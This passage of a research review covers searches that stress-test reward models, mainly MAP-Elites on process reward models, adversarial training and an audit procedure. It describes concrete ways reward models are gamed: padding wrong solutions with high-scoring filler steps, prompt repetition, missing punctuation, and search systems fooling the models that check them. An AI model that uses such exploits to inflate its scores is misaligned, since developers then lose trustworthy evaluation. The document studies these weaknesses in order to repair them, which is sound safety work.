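Dharna and colleagues also describe two MAP-Elites searches that exploited errors in the models checking their results. ACES, a system that fills an archive with programming puzzles, used one language model to write each puzzle and another to label the skills it required. In a test that started from only three puzzles, the first model added comments listing skills that the code didn't need, and the second copied them into its labels. Irrelevant code filled most of the archive. Rainbow Teaming, a search for prompts that make a language model respond unsafely, first used a classifier's probability of "unsafe" to measure success. It found prompts so unusual that the classifier misclassified safe responses as unsafe, and these prompts filled the archive.

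ACES solved the problem by hiding the comments from its labeller, and Rainbow Teaming solved it by using a judge that compared responses instead of scoring them. A full archive of supposed errors is little evidence of real ones until someone has independently checked a sample.

### A stress test with 25 cells

*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) applied MAP-Elites to process reward models, which score each step of a worked solution. Shihab and Afrin took correct solutions to GSM8K school mathematics problems and edited them to make the final answers wrong. They counted a reward-model error when the wrong solution scored higher than the correct original. A program checked the answers, so the results did not depend on a judge model that could be fooled.

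The archive was a grid of five families of edit, each at five sizes. The families differed in what they changed or added around the wrong answer. For each solution, the search tried 45 edits, starting with one from each family and followed by 40 variations of edits already in the archive.

Each step gets a score between 0 and 1, and the developer has to combine these into a score for the whole solution. Shihab and Afrin compared using the mean of the step scores with using the minimum. On 107 solutions, the search found 44 errors in Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B under mean scoring and one under minimum scoring. The 44 errors fell into ten of the 25 cells, and the largest raised the score by 0.294.

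Many of these errors were small, and a single problem could have several. Under mean scoring, about 17% of the problems had at least one error, 8% had one that raised the score by more than 0.05, and 3% had one that raised it by more than 0.2.

The difference between mean and minimum scoring follows from simple algebra. Suppose a solution has *k* steps with a mean score of *r̄*, and an edit adds *m* steps with a mean score of *ū*. The mean then changes by

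$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar{u} - \bar{r})$$

so padding raises the mean whenever the added steps score better than the existing average. For example, a correct solution with steps at 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 has a mean of 0.80. If an edit spoils the last step and its score falls to 0.3, the mean falls to 0.70. Four added steps at 0.95 bring it up to 0.825, and the wrong solution now beats the correct one. The minimum falls from 0.7 to 0.3 and stays there, because added steps can't remove the weakest one.

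A control experiment supports this explanation. Shihab and Afrin repeated the search with five plainer kinds of edit, all of which made the final answer wrong. Two of them also added harmless filler, and the other three only damaged the solution. All 47 errors under mean scoring came from the two kinds with filler, so the added text didn't have to be persuasive.

Minimum scoring isn't a complete defence. An edit can still raise the minimum by rewriting the lowest-scoring step, and one unfairly low step score can give a correct solution a low overall score. On MATH-500, a set of harder problems, the search found 41 errors under mean scoring and 19 under minimum scoring. The largest increase was 0.232 with the mean but only 0.020 with the minimum.

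A second reward model, from the RLHFlow project, shows why the size of errors matters as well as their number. The search filled every cell and found 645 errors under mean scoring and 675 under minimum scoring, but none raised the score by more than 0.005. The count alone would make this model look far worse than Qwen's, even though its errors would hardly matter in practice. A third model, Skywork-o1, appeared to have no errors because the test software misread its output as zero every time. Shihab and Afrin excluded that result.

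The stress test supports the hypothesis less strongly than its ten filled cells might suggest. Each family has only five cells, so the errors came from at least two families, but padding dominated the first, smaller run. All 20 errors the researchers later collected to repair the model came from a single padding family. The archive may therefore contain one weakness at several sizes and in slightly different forms.

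### Did the archive search find more?

Shihab and Afrin also gave three simpler searches the same budget of 45 edits per problem. The table shows the share of cells in which each search found an error. The last two columns come from a later comparison on half of the problems, which also measured the average size of the largest error per problem:

| Search | Cells with an error | Cells, later comparison | Average largest error |
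|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.021 |
| Random edits | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.022 |
| Every cell in turn | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.024 |
| Single objective | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.009 |

The single-objective search was narrow, as the hypothesis predicts. It also found smaller errors, so concentrating on the highest score didn't help it find the highest score. But two methods without an archive, random edits and a plain list of all the cells, did at least as well as MAP-Elites.

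This grid is too small to test whether archive search is useful. With 45 edits and 25 cells, a program can try every cell once and most of them twice. Even random choice reaches an average of about 21 cells per problem, and the experiment covered many problems. On a grid of 576 cells, 45 edits could reach at most 8% of the cells, so the search's choice of which cells to try next would matter much more.

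The edits were also templates, so a program could produce one for any cell directly. As in the poetry experiment, archive search adds little when direct requests work.

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) searched a more open space by having a language model propose possible biases in plain words and refine them over several generations. They found, for example, that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favours responses with redundant spacing or invented content. Their method worked better than choosing the best from one large batch of proposals, which supports repeated refinement but doesn't show that a grid of cells would add anything.

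### Why 96% coverage can hide a large error

A developer who reports 40% coverage could mean several things. Shihab and Afrin distinguish three:

- Visitation coverage is the share of cells in which the search tried at least one valid edit.
- Exploit coverage is the share in which it found a proven error, such as the 0.40 for Qwen's model.
- Robustness coverage is the share for which, after a repair, there is a proven upper limit on the error that remains.

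Robustness coverage is the hardest to establish. Finding no errors in a new search of a repaired cell is encouraging, but the search may have missed one.

It's tempting to think that repairing 96% of the cells leaves about 4% of the original danger. Shihab and Afrin tested this with a simulated grid of 576 cells, in which they knew the largest error in every cell. After each search, they reduced the error in every cell it had found to 0.0167, on a scale where the worst original error was 1:

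| Share of cells repaired | Worst remaining error |
|---|---|
| 29% | 1.00 |
| 55% | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
| 96% | 0.62 |
| 99.8% | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.02 |

At 96% coverage, the worst remaining error was 62% of the original maximum. No formula based only on the share of repaired cells could rule out an error this large. If every cell has an equally bad error and a developer perfectly repairs all but one, the worst error is unchanged, however many cells the grid has.

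The share of repaired cells does limit the average error. Let ρ be that share, ε the upper limit in the repaired cells, *U* the worst original error in the other cells, and ζ the most by which the repair makes any of those other cells worse. Then

$$\text{average error} \le \rho\,\varepsilon + (1-\rho)(U + \zeta)$$

In the simulation ζ is zero, so the average at 96% coverage is at most 0.96 × 0.0167 + 0.04 × 0.62, or about 0.04. That may be good enough if future responses fall evenly over the cells, but it's much less reassuring if a policy trains against the reward model, because training moves probability towards whatever scores highest, including responses in the one bad cell.

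A limit on the worst error requires knowing how far any possible edit can lie from one that the developer has tested. Shihab and Afrin prove this in what they call a metric-cover theorem:

$$\text{worst error} \le \varepsilon + L\,r$$

Here ε is the largest error that remains among the tested edits, *r* is the greatest distance from any possible edit to the nearest tested one, and *L* is the most the error can change per unit of distance. If ε is 0.02, *L* is 0.46 and *r* is 0.1, no error can exceed 0.066. Testing more edits lowers the limit only if it reduces *r*.

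The researchers tried the formula on Qwen's archive, with a distance of 1 between families and up to 1 more for size. With 5, 10, 15 or 20 tested cells, *r* stayed at 1 because at least one whole family was missing, and the formula gave 0.48, more than any error they had found. The result fell to 0.02 only when all 25 cells were tested. They stress that neither number is a guarantee, partly because the rate of change they used, 0.46, is only the largest they observed. The distance also depends only on the cells, although two edits in the same cell can be quite different texts. For ordinary language, nobody can yet measure *r* or *L* convincingly, so the theorem is more useful as a list of what a guarantee would need.

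### Repairing the reward model

Shihab and Afrin then trained Qwen's model to correct the errors. They used 53 problems to find errors for training and kept 54 for testing. For each error, the training loss was

$$\max\big(0,\; S_{\text{edited}} - S_{\text{correct}} + 0.10\big)$$

where the two *S* are the scores of the edited and the correct solution. If the correct solution scores 0.80 and the edited one 0.83, the loss is 0.13, and it reaches zero once the edited solution falls to 0.70. A second term kept the scores of normal solutions close to their old values, since a model could otherwise reduce the loss by changing all its scores.

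Before the repair, a search found errors on 8 of the 54 test problems. Afterwards, a new search found errors on 2 to 4, depending on the training run. The largest increase in score fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212, so the worst error was still more than half as large as before. The repaired model was better at ranking correct solutions above corrupted ones, but its scores were less accurate as probabilities because they rose for both correct and corrupted solutions.

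Training on errors clearly helped, whatever their source, so the archive wasn't responsible for this improvement. When the researchers trained on errors from random edits, errors from a search of every cell, or only the strongest errors, each repair left errors on two problems, with 13 training pairs compared with 20 from the archive. Extra training on normal solutions changed nothing.

This comparison couldn't have shown much benefit from variety, because all 20 archive errors were in the same padding family. The researchers had also planned to leave one family out of the repair and test on it, but every available error was in that family. A fairer test needs a reward model with several unrelated weaknesses.

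### Training an adversary

Bukharin and colleagues don't use a grid. They train a language model to write responses that one reward model, the target, likes and a second one dislikes. For a response *y*, this adversary receives the reward

$$R_{\text{target}}(y) - \lambda\, R_{\text{second}}(y)$$

provided that the target scores the response above the average for an ordinary policy on that prompt. Otherwise it gets a large penalty. The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12, so a low score from the second model matters more than a very high one from the target. With λ at 10, a response that the two models score at 2 and −1.5 earns 17, while one that they score at 3 and 2.5 earns −22, even though the target likes it more.

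Four annotators then checked 50 pairs for each method. The table shows how often they confirmed that the target had preferred the worse response. The comparison method trains a policy on the target's score for three times as long as is useful:

| Target reward model | Adversary | Training on the score alone |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 83% | 24% |
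| Nemotron-4-340B | 79% | 18% |

Optimizing responses for the highest score is a poor way to find errors, because the responses are often good apart from quirks such as excessive formatting. Each of the three target reward models had a different weakness. One overrated responses that repeated the prompt, another long texts with nonsense in the middle, and the third text without punctuation. Judge models would have missed some of these errors. Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the errors in the 70-billion-parameter model, while people confirmed 83%.

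Bukharin and colleagues repair a reward model by adding preference pairs to its training data, with the adversary's responses as rejected and ordinary ones as chosen. They then train a new reward model and a new adversary. After two rounds, the adversary no longer succeeded. Policies could train against the repaired models for two to three times as many steps before the policies' quality declined. The process took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

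About 1,000 adversarial pairs worked best, and more made the trained policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the pairs are too alike and the reward model overfits to them. Their explanation is the most direct hint that variety among errors could matter, but they didn't test it. A developer could sort the adversary's responses into an archive, take an equal number from each cell and compare that set with 1,000 responses chosen at random.

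In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train a generator and a reward model together. The generator rewrites a correct step of a mathematical solution. It gets 1 point if the new step is wrong and the reward model accepts it, 0 if it is wrong and the reward model rejects it, and −1 if it is still correct. The reward model gains a point for each correct judgement and loses one for each mistake. Half of the solution steps it trains on are correct ones from the dataset, and half come from current and earlier versions of the generator. The earlier versions are included so that the reward model can still recognise old errors.

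The paper reports that language models solved 3.4 percentage points more problems when guided by this reward model than by the best earlier one, and 5.3 points more on unfamiliar tasks. A simple average of the scores in its main table gives a smaller overall gain of about 2.3 points. The largest gain in the table was 5.2 points, on OlympiadBench.

Variety seems to matter here too. Training includes an entropy bonus for varied outputs, and accuracy fell from 85.2% to 80.9% without it. But the bonus also stabilises training, so lost variety may not explain the fall. Even with the bonus, the reward model accepted solutions that applied a theorem where its conditions didn't hold. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator had trouble producing such errors. An archive with a cell for misapplied theorems would at least have shown whether the generator produced any.

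### When unusual responses get the wrong label

Reward models tend to misjudge unusual responses, which makes these responses useful for finding errors. The same tendency is a disadvantage in preference training, where developers often rely on the same reward model to label the candidates, so increasing variety can produce more false labels.

Suppose a reward model correctly labels 90% of the pairs with two common responses, but only 70% of those with a rare one. If a more varied candidate set raises the share of pairs with a rare response from 10% to 50%, the share of wrong labels rises from 12% to 20%. The mistakes may also be systematic. If the model consistently underrates fungi, each extra pair with a fungus trains the policy to avoid them.

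Reward thresholds, which DivPO and ReDiPO use to exclude bad responses, are also less reliable for rare responses. Suppose the reward model's errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points for common responses and 1.5 for rare ones. A bad response whose correct score is 2 points below the threshold would pass about 0.003% of the time if it is common and 9% if it is rare. A good response whose correct score is 1 point above the threshold would fail 2% of the time if it is common and 25% if it is rare. A method that then picks the rarest response above the threshold will favour the bad responses that passed by mistake.

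*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports a long, wrong answer to a mathematics problem that scored higher than 99.8% of all the responses in the test. The paper's remedy is to lower the reward of responses that look unfamiliar, which correctly marked down that answer. But it could also mark down an excellent response because the reward model has seen few like it.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, also look for good responses that a reward model wrongly rejects. In a DPO experiment with their repaired reward model, response quality held up but diversity fell slightly. A developer who repairs a reward model should therefore measure both its accuracy and the diversity of responses from policies trained with it.

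Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, compared the scores of six leading reward models with human judgments of responses to open-ended prompts. They collected 25 ratings for each of 750 responses and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs. The scores matched the average human rating less well when they looked only at responses of similar quality, or only at those on which people disagreed most.

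Part of this drop could occur because the responses vary less in quality. Suppose human ratings have a standard deviation of 1, and a reward model's scores equal those ratings plus random errors with the same standard deviation. The correlation between scores and ratings is then 0.71. If we keep only responses of similar quality, so that human ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.45, even though the reward model's errors are no larger.

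The study also concerns responses that people disagree about, which aren't necessarily unusual. People can disagree about a response built on a common idea, such as a child spirit, even if they all enjoy one built on a rare idea, such as a fungus. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes the study's claims about uniform outputs but doesn't examine its reward-model results.

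A direct test would compare the reward model's mistakes on common and rare responses that people rate equally highly. None of these studies includes such a test, so the size of the problem is unknown. Until someone measures it, developers have good reason to send pairs with rare responses to human annotators first and let the reward model label the rest.

### An audit procedure

A developer can combine these methods to audit a reward model before using it to label diverse candidates:

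1. Decide what counts as an error before searching. Use a program where one can check the answer. Elsewhere, show people pairs without the scores and let them say that both responses are acceptable. Use disagreement between reward models only to choose which pairs people see.
2. Test the software on a few responses with known scores. If every score comes out the same, fix this first, or a broken test will look like a perfect reward model.
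3. Build a grid from the kinds of response that matter for the task and the surface features that might distort a score, such as length. To find such features, *RewardExplainer* (2026) extracted six possible biases from just 50 scored pairs. Include a place for responses that fit nowhere else.
4. Search in both directions, for bad responses with high scores and good ones with low scores. Divide the budget equally between random sampling, direct requests for each cell and archive search. If archive search finds nothing extra, stop paying for it.
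5. Have people check a sample from every cell, including cells with no apparent errors. If they check 30 random responses from a cell and find no error, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%. Checking 25 cells this way takes 750 reviews.
6. Report visitation, exploit and robustness coverage separately, with the size of the largest error in each cell. Count errors at several thresholds, and calculate the uncertainty over prompts, because many errors may come from the same one.
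7. Estimate how often the current policy writes each kind of overrated response. In one run in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a policy wrote only 5 responses of the relevant kind in 76,800 samples and never learned to exploit the judge. An error that the policy often triggers is more urgent, but methods that make candidates more varied can also make a rare error common, so repeat the estimate with those candidates.
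8. Repair the reward model with errors from as many kinds as possible. Mix in normal pairs, and include good unusual responses as chosen ones. Otherwise the model may learn that anything unusual is bad.
9. Search again with new prompts, new starting points and at least one family of errors that the repair didn't include. Check ordinary ranking accuracy and the diversity of a policy trained on the new labels.
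10. Stop when a full round finds no new kind of error or the budget runs out, and report which of the two happened. *BiasScope* (2026) uses a similar rule in its search for the biases of judge models. Run the audit again whenever the reward model changes or the policy starts to write new kinds of response.
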